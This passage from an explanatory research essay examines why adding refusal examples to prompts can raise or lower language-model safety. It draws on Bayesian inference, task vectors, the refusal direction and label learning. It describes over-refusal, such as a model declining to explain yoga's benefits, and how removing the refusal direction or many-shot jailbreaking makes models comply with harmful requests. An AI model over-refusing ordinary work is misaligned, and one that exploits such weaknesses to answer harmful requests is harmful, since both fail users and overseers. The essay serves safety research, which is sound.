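After n examples, the weights are proportional to 0.90 × 1ⁿ, 0.0999 × 2ⁿ and 0.0001 × 2.5ⁿ. With five examples these are 0.90, 3.197 and 0.0098, which sum to 4.107. The probability of refusal is (0.90 × 0.90 + 3.197 × 0.99 + 0.0098 × 0.50) / 4.107, or 0.97. The same calculation gives the other rows.

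| Refusal examples | Weight: ordinary assistant | Weight: strict refuser | Weight: red-team transcripts | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 22% | 78% | 0.2% | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 98% | 0.9% | 0.98 |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 92% | 8% | 0.95 |
| 30 | under 0.1% | 55% | 45% | 0.77 |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% | 0.51 |

Refusal peaks at nine examples and drops below its starting level at twenty-four. At first the examples mostly move weight from the ordinary assistant to the strict refuser, which raises refusal. The red-team concept's weight grows slightly faster throughout, but it starts so much lower that it doesn't exceed the strict refuser's until the thirty-first example.

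The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a model. The 2.5 is the product of two ratios. A refusal is 0.50/0.90 = 0.56 times as probable in the red-team transcripts as from the ordinary assistant, so the explanation needs a harmful request to be 4.5 times as probable there to reach 2.5. If Assumption 4.2 held, the likelihoods would be 1, 1.1 and 0.56. The red-team concept would become less probable with each example, and the probability of refusal would rise from 0.91 to 0.94 at twenty examples and 0.98 at fifty.

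The outcome also depends on a small difference in likelihoods. If the red-team likelihood were 1.9 instead of 2.5, the strict refuser would stay ahead at any length. The prior matters less. Making red-team transcripts ten times as common at the start only moves the overtaking point from thirty-one examples to twenty-one. On this explanation, it is not surprising that some models would reverse and others with similar training would not.

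### Reversals and tipping points on other tasks

Nobody has observed the three-concept mechanism in refusal, but there is good evidence of related effects elsewhere. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) set out to explain "early ascent", their term for error that sometimes rises with the first examples and then falls as more are added. GPT-3 had shown this pattern on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scoring 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several.

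They model pretraining as a mixture of groups of similar tasks, where each group has its own typical inputs. The first few examples mainly change which group the model favours (task retrieval). If the inputs resemble those of the wrong group, the model retrieves the wrong task and its error rises. Further examples adjust the task itself to fit the demonstrated answers (task learning), and the error falls again. For tasks that are linear functions, they prove that early ascent, the initial rise in error, must occur if the misleading task does worse than no examples at all and tasks within each group vary little.

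In one of their illustrations, GPT-3.5 received an English question about the colour of apples, its Korean translation, and then an English question about the colour of bananas. The model should have translated the banana question, but it answered it in Korean, apparently because the inputs were questions and questions usually get answers. Assumption 4.2 rules out this effect. In early ascent, however, performance gets worse and then better, which is the opposite order from a refusal peak.

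Lin and Lee also predicted, and then found, that early examples retrieve a familiar skill and later ones teach an unfamiliar rule. They gave GPT-4 examples of a biased form of addition, in which the answers differ from the true sums. Measured against ordinary addition, its error rate was 75.0% with no examples, 33.9% with two, 49.3% with four and 85.1% with sixteen. Measured against the biased rule, its error rate fell from 100% with no examples to 16.8% with sixteen. They tested six different numbers of examples and found differences of forty percentage points or more, so the peak in accuracy on ordinary addition is much clearer than anyone has found for refusal examples.

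The parallel with refusal is incomplete, because the examples of biased addition contained wrong answers. A model that learned them well was bound to do worse at ordinary addition. Refusal examples demonstrate the behaviour the developer wants, so learning them well should strengthen refusal. Task learning would weaken refusal only if the model learned something narrower than the developer intended, such as declining only requests that closely resemble the examples. The proof that two concepts cannot produce a peak assumes that the concepts are fixed, but in Lin and Lee's model they change to fit the examples, so this explanation needs no third concept.

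The most precise measurements of examples as accumulating evidence come from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, and gave it up to 128 examples whose yes-or-no answers matched a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Leaving out the interventions on the model's internal state that they also tested, their formula for the log-odds of the persona after N examples is

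log o(N) = b + γ · N^(1−α).

Here b is the log-odds before any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α discounts later examples relative to earlier ones. With the invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of the persona's answer is 2% with no examples, 12% with four, 50% with sixteen and 88% with thirty-six. Behaviour changes little at first and then quickly, although the evidence grows throughout. The probability reaches 50% when the log-odds are zero, at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

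The formula predicted conditions left out of the fitting very well. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and its predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured ones. But the conditions that Bigelow and colleagues left out differed in the strength of the internal intervention, so the result doesn't show that a curve fitted to five examples can predict what happens at a hundred.

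For the refusal reversal, the more serious limitation is that they considered only two-way choices, a persona against everything else. N^(1−α) always grows with N, so their formula can produce a sudden change but never a peak. The version of the Bayesian account with the best quantitative support therefore cannot explain a rise and fall.

The discount α also slows the three-concept mechanism. If evidence in the invented case grew with the square root of the number of examples, the peak would move from nine examples to between 80 and 90, and the red-team concept would need about 960 to overtake the strict refuser. A reversal within twenty examples would then require each example to be much stronger evidence than the case assumes.

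### Whether models are Bayesian enough

One objection is that language models don't follow Bayes' rule. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that exact Bayesian prediction must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a Bayesian predictor sees fifty flips of a biased coin and gives a probability of heads on flip 51. If it then fills in flips 51 to 99 with guesses drawn from its own predictions, its probability of heads on flip 100 must be the same on average, because its guesses are not new data.

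Falck and colleagues ran the test on Llama-2, Mistral and several GPT models. On coin flips, most of the models passed when they filled in 25 further flips and deviated more often when they filled in 100. On data from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coin flips than the largest GPT-3, which Falck and colleagues suggest may be due to instruction tuning. That would be a problem for explaining refusal this way, because the same post-training produces refusal.

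Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such tests show models aren't exactly Bayesian, but reply that a model can break the rule and still come close to Bayesian prediction. After 256 random binary symbols, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss was 0.020 bits per symbol higher than an ideal Bayesian's, and the 14-billion-parameter version's was 0.011 bits higher. For comparison, a fair coin flip carries one bit. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, similarly found that the models they tested updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and that most of the errors came from poor priors.

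The reply works for coin flips, and the account needs only approximate inference. But the reply helps less with the reversal, which depends on a concept so rare that a model could pass every test of average accuracy on short prompts with or without it. In the invented case, deleting the red-team transcripts changes the probability of refusal at zero examples by less than 0.0001.

Results about coin flips also may not carry over to conversation. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical paper on causal learning, points out that Xie and colleagues' theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. It grants that trained models can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, which few people would dispute. The disagreement is over whether models actually infer anything corresponding to "strict refuser" or "red-team transcript".

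### Concepts invented after the fact

The most important objection for refusal is that this explanation can fit any result if we can add concepts freely. We could say the examples were evidence of a strict refuser if refusal rises, or of a red-team log if it falls. Because the explanation would fit either outcome, seeing one of them doesn't support it.

Qwen3-30B has a high safety rate on SODA and a low one on AgentHarm, and neither fits a red-team concept in which the assistant refuses half the time. The account would need yet another addition, a concept in which an assistant refuses the kind of task found in SODA but carries out the kind found in AgentHarm. Such a concept is possible, but the only evidence for it is the result it was meant to explain.

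Wang and colleagues' results raise a similar difficulty. Adding three examples of refusal to an instruction to refuse harmful requests improved safety in most models under the role-style prompt, but usually lowered it under the task-style prompt. This explanation predicts an improvement under both, since the instruction and the examples should be evidence for the same concept. One possible defense is that a stated task followed by worked examples resembles a test set more than a conversation, but the explanation gave no reason to expect this in advance.

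Some independent evidence supports the defence's claim that models infer a kind of speaker and that refusal depends on it. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) found that pushing two models towards a compliant persona suppressed most of their refusals. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) interpret the protective effect of benign examples in two of their four models as evidence for a "helpful and harmless" persona. However, they also found that later examples had more influence, which exact inference from independent examples would not produce. These results make the general idea more credible, but they don't show which concepts a reversal requires, so support for the account has to come from predictions made beforehand.

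### What the account predicts

The most direct test is to keep the refusals and change the requests. If refusal weakens because harmful requests are evidence about what kind of text this is, then replacing lurid requests with the mildly improper ones that ordinary users make should reduce or remove the effect. A list of twenty harmful requests with no responses should also weaken refusal. If it doesn't, the three-concept mechanism is wrong.

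The wording of the refusals should matter too. A refusal in the model's usual style is better evidence of an ordinary assistant than a scripted sentence the model would never write. Sun and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar wording caused Qwen3-30B's collapse. This fits the Bayesian account, which predicts that the model's own refusals would do less damage even in reply to identical requests.

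If refusal falls, it should also level off at the rate typical of the new concept, which is 0.50 in the invented case, and stay there as examples accumulate. If Qwen3-30B's refusal rate dropped to 22% at twenty examples and recovered to 60% at eighty, that would be hard to explain with a fixed set of concepts. It would be easier to explain with Lin and Lee's version, in which the concepts themselves can change.

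Instructions should delay a reversal without preventing it. In the invented case, a system prompt that made the strict refuser ten times as probable relative to red-team transcripts would postpone the overtaking point by about ten examples. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) calculates how many examples a description is worth to a simple Bayesian learner whose task has five unknown quantities. A precise description of all five is worth 106 examples at the start and still 103 after the learner has seen 100. A description of only three is worth 3.2 examples at the start but 44 after 100, because by then the examples have supplied what the description left out.

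Most system prompts are partial descriptions, since they ask for refusals without specifying which requests to refuse. By analogy, refusal examples and a safety instruction should work better together as examples are added, provided both point to the same concept. Wang and colleagues' theory predicts that adding examples to task-style prompts does more harm instead. Testing their task-style prompt with one, three, ten and thirty refusal examples would provide evidence for one theory over the other.

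Finally, a change of concept should affect more than refusal, because the concept affects everything the model writes. A model that treats its prompt as a red-team transcript should become more willing to carry out legitimate tasks as well as harmful ones, and its tone should change. The data are mixed. Qwen3-30B's over-refusal is compatible with a more compliant concept, but it started near zero and could hardly fall. Gemma4-4B's over-refusal started higher, yet it rose while the model's safety on AgentHarm declined.

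## Second explanation: examples push the model's internal state in a direction

The Bayesian account describes what a model infers from its prompt, but not where in the network this happens. The second explanation is that refusal examples may push the model's internal state, the numbers it computes for each token as it processes the prompt, towards refusing. This would explain why one or two examples can have a large effect and why over-refusal tends to rise with safety, but it explains less well why some models became less safe.

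### Compressing examples into a vector

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of thousands of numbers that work like coordinates in a space. Attention, a part of each layer, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The final token's activation at the last layer determines what the model writes next.

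Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, showed that a model can compress its examples into a single activation. Suppose the prompt is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", so that the activation couldn't contain the answer for corn. They ran the model up to a middle layer and copied the activation at the last arrow, which is the task vector. Then they gave the model "Corn →" with no examples and overwrote the arrow's activation with the copy. Across 18 simple tasks, models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples. Without examples or a vector, the models' accuracy was only 10–20%.

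The vector can override examples still in the prompt. When Hendel and colleagues showed a model examples of turning verbs into the past tense but inserted the vector for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The later layers seem to rely much more on the vector than on the examples.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the network that carry this summary. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information separately. The researchers gave GPT-J examples with shuffled answers, which hid the rule, then restored the normal output of one head at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They added up the average outputs of the ten most influential heads to get a "function vector". Adding this vector to the model's internal state on prompts without examples raised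 GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. The same method raised Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%.

Most of these tasks have one-word answers, whereas refusing affects the whole response. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels!*, studied longer responses by giving examples of good assistant answers to Llama-2-7B, a model without post-training. The examples strongly changed the model's predictions at the tokens separating the request from the response and at the start of the response, but had little effect later. Liu and colleagues could get better answers by replacing the examples with a vector after ten tokens than by keeping them throughout. This mechanism should apply well to refusal, because the first few words of a response often determine whether the model refuses.

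### Where one vector is not enough

A single vector can't hold everything in a set of examples. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector works like one example blended from all the originals. In the simplified transformers they analyse, the prediction for a new input x from examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) is proportional to

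Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x),

so each example's answer counts according to how closely its input matches the new one. A blended example has only one input, x̄, and one answer, ȳ, and gives ȳ (x̄ · x). Every prediction is then a multiple of the same answer. Dong and colleagues inferred that task vectors should fail on certain one-to-one mappings that need more than this, and confirmed the failure in real language models.

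Blending twenty refusals loses little because the answers are nearly identical. But a blend is a poor representation of the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer, and a prompt containing only refusals doesn't show where that boundary is anyway.

Task vectors also fail on some tasks that look easy. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, extracted vectors from prompts with up to 32 examples. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, more examples gave better vectors. The other two were counting the colours or fruits in a short list. The models got better at these with more examples, but even the vectors from 32-example prompts recovered less than half of that accuracy. Judging whether a request is harmful could be similarly hard to compress into a vector. But a chat model has already learned to judge this in post-training,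 so the vector may only have to make it more willing to refuse.

### The refusal direction

There is good evidence that such a push can control refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just before the response. For each layer and token position, they subtracted one average from the other:

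r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless ones).

This method is called difference of means. They kept the candidate direction that best controlled refusal with little change to the model's other behaviour. If r̂ is r scaled to length one, the product r̂ · h measures how far an activation h lies along the refusal direction.

Arditi and colleagues tested the direction by removing it and by adding it. To remove it, they replaced every activation h with h − (r̂ · h) r̂. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then began to answer them. Adding r made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused a request for the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Both effects appeared in all 13 open models tested, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

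However, refusal may not depend entirely on this direction. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. A prompt may therefore affect refusal partly through other mechanisms. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, though steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

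The direction also partly reflects how refusals are worded. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced it, in the small model OLMo-2 1B, to the way refusals in the training data begin. Training on more varied openings could make refusal harder to remove. Because the direction depends partly on wording, a scripted refusal in an unfamiliar style might produce a weaker push than one in the model's own words. This is another possible reading of Sun and colleagues' suspicion about Qwen3-30B.

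### A push towards refusal

Putting the two ideas together gives a simple model. Let h(x) be the activation for a request x with no examples, and v(D) the vector that a set of examples D adds. The request's position along the refusal direction is then

s(x, D) = r̂ · h(x) + r̂ · v(D),

and the model refuses when s is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5, a disguised harmful request sits at 4 and a harmless one at 1. A push of 2 moves them to 6 and 3, so the model refuses only the harmful one. A push of 5 moves them to 9 and 6, and it refuses both. Because v(D) doesn't depend on x, the examples make the model more willing to refuse without making it better at telling the two requests apart.

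Safety instructions seem to work in a similar way. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on 100 harmful questions and 100 harmless ones that used the same verbs, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a bridge. Without a safety instruction, the models' activations already separated the two groups well. Adding one hardly improved the separation but tended to move both groups towards refusal. For OpenChat-3.5, one such instruction cut compliance with the harmful questions from 67% to 12% and raised refusal of the harmless ones only from 0% to 2%. Llama-2-Chat already refused all the harmful questions, so the instruction could not improve its results there, and its refusals of harmless ones rose from 4% to 21%.

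A larger and more recent test points the same way. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes unsafe from safe requests better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily. A push toward refusal that is the same for every request raises z(H) and z(F) equally, so it lowers c without changing d′. In all 13 models, c was lower under system prompts that put refusing first than under prompts that put answering first. The type of prompt had a small effect on d′ and a much larger one on c. The result is less certain for the newest models,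 including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, because each was tested on only about 30 requests.

These experiments used instructions, but the same arithmetic gives a rough test of refusal examples. For Llama-3.3-70B, Sun and colleagues' figures imply that twenty refusal examples raised z by about 2.0 on AgentHarm and about 1.4 on legitimate tasks. Most of the change is therefore a greater willingness to refuse in general, with a smaller improvement in telling harmful tasks from legitimate ones. The comparison is loose because the two sets of tasks differ and a task can count as safe without a refusal.

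For Gemma4-4B, z fell by about 0.3 on AgentHarm and rose by about 0.2 on legitimate tasks. Both changes are small, but Qwen3-30B shows the same pattern, with a drop of 1.1 on AgentHarm and a slight rise in over-refusal. A push that doesn't depend on the request can't move refusal in opposite directions on harmful and legitimate tasks, so the simplest version of this explanation fails for the two models where an explanation is most needed.

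### What more examples should do

The effect of including more examples depends on whether the model adds their pushes or averages them. Suppose each refusal example contributes a push of 2. Twenty examples give a push of 40 if the model adds them, but only 2, the same as one example, if it averages them. With averaging, the extra examples only make the push less dependent on which examples the developer chose.

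Attention tends to average the examples' effects, because the weights a head gives to earlier tokens sum to one. The examples share that weight with the rest of the prompt, so adding more of them increases their share. If that other text gets as much weight as two examples, n examples get n/(n + 2) of the total, which is 33% for one, 71% for five and 91% for twenty. The push would then rise quickly and level off. Most of the over-refusal in Sun and colleagues' Llama models likewise appeared within the first five examples.

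Direct measurements of task vectors fit averaging better than adding, but not perfectly. Li and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 models, the vectors varied less and usually became shorter as examples accumulated. In some Qwen3 models, the vectors tended to become longer and more variable. Bigelow and colleagues found that the vector for a psychopathic persona in Llama-3.1-8B grew substantially after the first example and slowly after that, as they report in an appendix to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. When they scaled the vectors to equal length, those computed with examples in the prompt had a weaker effect than one computed without any, and they could not explain why.

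Levelling off in behaviour is weaker evidence, because a model that already refuses nearly everything can't refuse much more, even if the push keeps growing. Bigelow and colleagues allow for this by working in log-odds, where a push of size m adds a constant amount, a · m, to the effect of the examples. In the earlier illustration of their formula, the persona's answer reached 50% at sixteen examples, and a push worth 2 in log-odds would lower that to four. So the Bayesian and internal accounts can both be true, since a push may be how the network carries out the inference.

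A very large push could also cause a reversal. When Bigelow and colleagues multiplied their steering vectors far enough, steering stopped working and the models' yes-or-no answers drifted towards chance, even with many examples in the prompt. If refusal examples pushed that hard, refusal would rise and then fall. Twenty examples are unlikely to push that hard, because the breakdown came from artificially enlarged vectors. With up to 128 examples and no added push, the persona's answers only levelled off.

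Alternatively, the vector might encode something narrower than refusal. Twenty short apologies might push an agent to answer briefly in text without affecting how it judges harm, and that effect might not carry over to other kinds of requests. Even vectors for simple tasks transfer imperfectly. With Todd and colleagues' vectors and no examples, GPT-J averaged 40.0% accuracy across 20 other prompt formats, compared with 57.5% in the original format.

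Poor transfer could explain why Qwen3-30B gained so much on SODA and nothing on AgentHarm, but not why its safety on AgentHarm collapsed. A vector that fails to transfer should leave safety there roughly where it started. For safety to collapse, the examples would have to push the model away from refusing those particular requests, and this explanation gives no reason why they would.

### Examples as temporary fine-tuning

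A related theory treats the push as a kind of training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, argue that reading examples changes a model's activations much as fine-tuning on them would, except that the change lasts only for that prompt. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who tested retrieved refusal examples.)

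They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful-compliance examples before a fixed harmful request and plotted the activation at the final token on a two-dimensional map built from ordinary harmful and benign prompts. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the activation began among the harmful prompts and moved steadily towards the benign ones as the number of examples grew. With sixteen examples, it was clearly on the benign side.

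If harmful examples push the model's internal state in one direction, a refusal example might push it back. After the user's request, Chen, Zhang and colleagues added one fixed example in which someone asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines. They compared this with a standard in-context defence that inserts ten refusal examples. The table shows how often many-shot jailbreaking succeeded on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

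| Model | No defence | Ten refusal examples | One refusal example after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

Placement matters far more than the number of examples here, since the same single example at the start of Llama's prompt left attack success at 58.0%. The defence also cut the success of attacks that build up over a conversation to 0% for all four models. It had little effect on harmless requests, as over-refusal rose by at most 1.6 points and Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 78.1% to 77.8%.

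The length of the attacks in the table is uncertain. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe them as having 32 harmful examples, but elsewhere they report the same undefended rates for Llama at 64 examples and for Qwen at 256. This doesn't change the conclusion, because the improvement is large and attack success stayed at or below about 4% when they varied the attack from 32 to 256 examples.

The theory is much weaker than the defence. Its formula for the change in a request's activation is

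ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z · ∇L,

where N is the number of examples, η is the size of the training step, ∇L is the change in weights that one example calls for, and ∇Z converts a change in weights into a change in activation. Suppose every example contributes the same amount, g. The sum is then N · g, and dividing by N leaves a change of size η · g, whether there is one example or sixteen. The formula therefore predicts no growth from repeating similar examples, although growth is what the theory was meant to explain.

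Removing the division would make the drift grow with the number of examples, as it does in Chen, Zhang and colleagues' formula for real fine-tuning. But then 256 harmful examples should push eight times as hard as 32 and be much harder to counter with a single refusal example. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a refusal produces an unusually large and concentrated update, but they didn't measure it.

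The formula is also a first-order approximation, which is accurate only for small changes. The observed drift moves a request from one side of the map to the other, and that may well be too large a change for the approximation to be accurate.

Another problem is that the theory doesn't account for where the refusal example is placed. It adds a harmful shift and a safe shift to the activation of the request, and the sum is the same in any order. In a transformer of this kind, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a refusal example placed after the request can't change the request's activations. It can only affect later ones, including those from which the model starts its answer. The correction may still happen there, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues tracked activations only as harmful examples accumulated and didn't measure the shift after adding the refusal.

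The measured drift may not be along the refusal direction. The map used to measure it separates harmful prompts from benign ones, and *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) cites evidence that models can encode harmfulness and refusal separately. The harmful examples might make the request seem less harmful to the model, or the model might still judge it harmful but be less inclined to refuse it.

### The missing measurement

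No one seems to have published a measurement of how a request moves along the refusal direction as refusal examples accumulate. The closest results come from studies of safety instructions, examples of harmful compliance, and personas. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) gave Llama-2-13B different personas and found a correlation of 0.98 between position along the model's refusal direction at a middle layer and attack success. The reported significance level implies only about five data points, but the study shows that the measurement is practical.

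For Qwen3-30B, a researcher could find the refusal direction using prompts without examples, then measure where AgentHarm, SODA and legitimate tasks lie along it after zero, one, three, five, ten and twenty refusal examples. If the AgentHarm tasks moved away from refusal while the SODA tasks moved towards it, the explanation could still hold, but the push would have to depend on the request. If both moved towards refusal while safety on AgentHarm collapsed, something other than this direction would have to be responsible. To test causation, the researcher could add the direction to the model's internal state after twenty examples, which should restore refusal if the examples had weakened it by pushing the state away from refusal.

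## Third explanation: examples teach the form of an answer more than the rule behind it

Refusal examples show most plainly what a refusal looks like, which is usually a short apology. A model could learn this form without learning which requests call for it. The first two explanations assume instead that the examples make a model more inclined to refuse. Learning only the form would explain why extra refusal examples soon stop helping and why they lead models to decline legitimate requests. It doesn't explain as well why some models became less safe.

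### Examples with the wrong labels

The idea comes from research on classification, where each example pairs a text with a label, such as a film review with "positive". In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels with random ones, so an enthusiastic review might be labelled "negative". Across 26 datasets and six language models, performance with sixteen examples usually fell by no more than five percentage points, much less than it should have if the models had learned the task from the examples.

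Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when models predicted the label directly. When Min and colleagues listed only texts or only labels instead of pairs, models did about as well as with no examples. They concluded that examples mainly show a model the kind of input, the possible answers and the layout, while the rule connecting inputs to answers comes from pretraining.

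Using more than eight examples also brought little improvement, whether the labels were correct or random. Min and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the layout and the possible answers from a few examples, and that more examples mainly help a learner connect inputs to labels. If refusal examples work the same way, the first few should provide most of the benefit. That fits the small gains from adding a third and fourth retrieved example.

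### When labels do matter

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) argues in response that averages hide large differences between tasks. For GPT-J on a hate-speech dataset, the gap between entirely correct and entirely wrong labels reached 80 points. Over 17 datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 0.31 points for each one-point drop in the share of correct labels. Random labels on a two-way task are right half the time, so this rate implies a loss of about 15 points, several times what Min and colleagues found. The difference may come partly from how the models chose their answers. Many of Min and colleagues' results use a method that scores each label by how well it predicts the text, and *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* found that wrong labels do less harm under this method.

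Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested Llama and Falcon models with every number of examples that fit in the prompt. Random labels did more harm as examples were added, often lowering the probability of the right answer before accuracy changed much. The models could also learn to tell which of two of the researchers had written a private message, a rule that was certainly absent from their training data.

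In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguish recognising a familiar task from learning a new one. A model given examples with random labels can only recognise the task. If the labels are arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1, assigned afresh for each prompt, the model has to learn which label means what. Across 16 datasets, performance with random labels stayed roughly flat with more examples or larger models. Performance with arbitrary labels improved with more examples, but only in large models. With sixteen examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with the usual ones.

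A harder test is to reverse every label, so that following the examples means getting the answers wrong. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that this cut the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI instruction-following model, from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of Google's PaLM dropped as low as 31%, but that of its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance. Instruction tuning, a part of post-training, seems to have made the model stick more firmly to the labels' usual meanings.

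These findings are largely compatible. A few examples mostly identify a task the model already knows, while a longer list can teach a large model a new rule. But a list of refusals contains only one kind of answer, so it helps the model recognise the task and teaches it almost nothing about which requests to refuse and which to answer. Even a model that learns well from examples is therefore unlikely to improve much after the first few.

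### Newer models, same questions

The models in this debate date from 2023 or earlier, and many had no instruction tuning. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) repeated the reversed-label test on eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Eight correctly labelled film reviews raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 90.4% to 92.5%, while eight with reversed labels lowered it to 47.4%. This is close to guessing, so the model had neither kept the old rule nor adopted the new one.

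Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot reverse their labels, citing a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But that measure counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do, so it is always zero. The accuracy figures don't settle the question either, because sentiment accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points with one reversed example and by more than 40 with eight, and it might have kept falling with more examples. Kossen and colleagues used longer prompts and found that models could follow reversed labels better than chance, though they were less certain than with ordinary labels.

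The closest parallel to a block of refusals is an experiment in *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026). Liu gave six base models, which have had no post-training, eight examples all labelled "cat", then had them choose between "cat" and "dog" for descriptions of dogs. None got more than 12% right. Qwen3-8B's result is the clearest, because it got 86% right with balanced labels, while some of the smaller models were barely above chance. It got 0% right with eight "cat" labels and 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog".

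The models could still tell cats from dogs. In Llama-3.2-1B, Liu could read the correct answer from the middle layers almost every time, but later layers replaced it with the repeated label. Similarly, a model that declines a harmless request after twenty refusals may still represent the request as harmless internally.

Chat models are probably less vulnerable. When Liu used the normal chat layout with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gap between balanced and one-label prompts was 18 points, compared with 52 to 87 points for instruction-tuned models given plain text. The benefit of the chat layout varied between model families, though. Sun and colleagues also found that chat models still accepted most legitimate tasks after twenty refusals.

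### Ten refusals and the rules they fit

Suppose a prompt contains ten harmful requests, each followed by a refusal. The developer intends the rule "refuse harmful requests", but the examples fit "refuse everything" equally well, and they may also fit "refuse any request that mentions something dangerous". The rules differ only on requests the prompt doesn't include.

| Possible rule | The ten harmful requests | "What is the capital of France?" | "How do I kill a frozen computer process?" |
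|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refuse anything that mentions danger | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |
| Refuse harmful requests | Refuse | Answer | Answer |

An eleventh refusal of the same kind would rule out neither rule. Adding the question about France with a helpful answer rules out "refuse everything", but only the question about the computer process rules out the second rule. The most useful benign examples are therefore harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

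Each additional refusal can slightly favour the wrong rule. Suppose the model initially gives "refuse everything" a weight of 1% and the developer's rule, "refuse harmful requests", a weight of 99%, leaving the middle rule aside. If an assistant following the developer's rule fails to refuse one harmful request in ten, each refusal is 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as probable under "refuse everything". That rule's weight grows to 2.8% after ten refusals, 7.7% after twenty and 66% after fifty. If the prompt also includes one benign request that is answered, and an assistant that refuses everything would answer it by mistake only 1% of the time, the odds of "refuse everything" fall by a factor of 100. Its weight after twenty refusals then drops below 0.1%.

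This calculation uses Bayes' rule, so the form explanation is compatible with the Bayesian one. Its claim is narrower, that refusal examples don't determine where the boundary lies. In the calculation, the weight of "refuse everything" grows slowly at first and fastest at about forty-four refusals, but over-refusal in Sun and colleagues' Llama models rose quickly at first and then slowed. That pattern fits copying a form after a few examples better than it fits a gradual choice between rules.

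### Refusing without the refusal sentence

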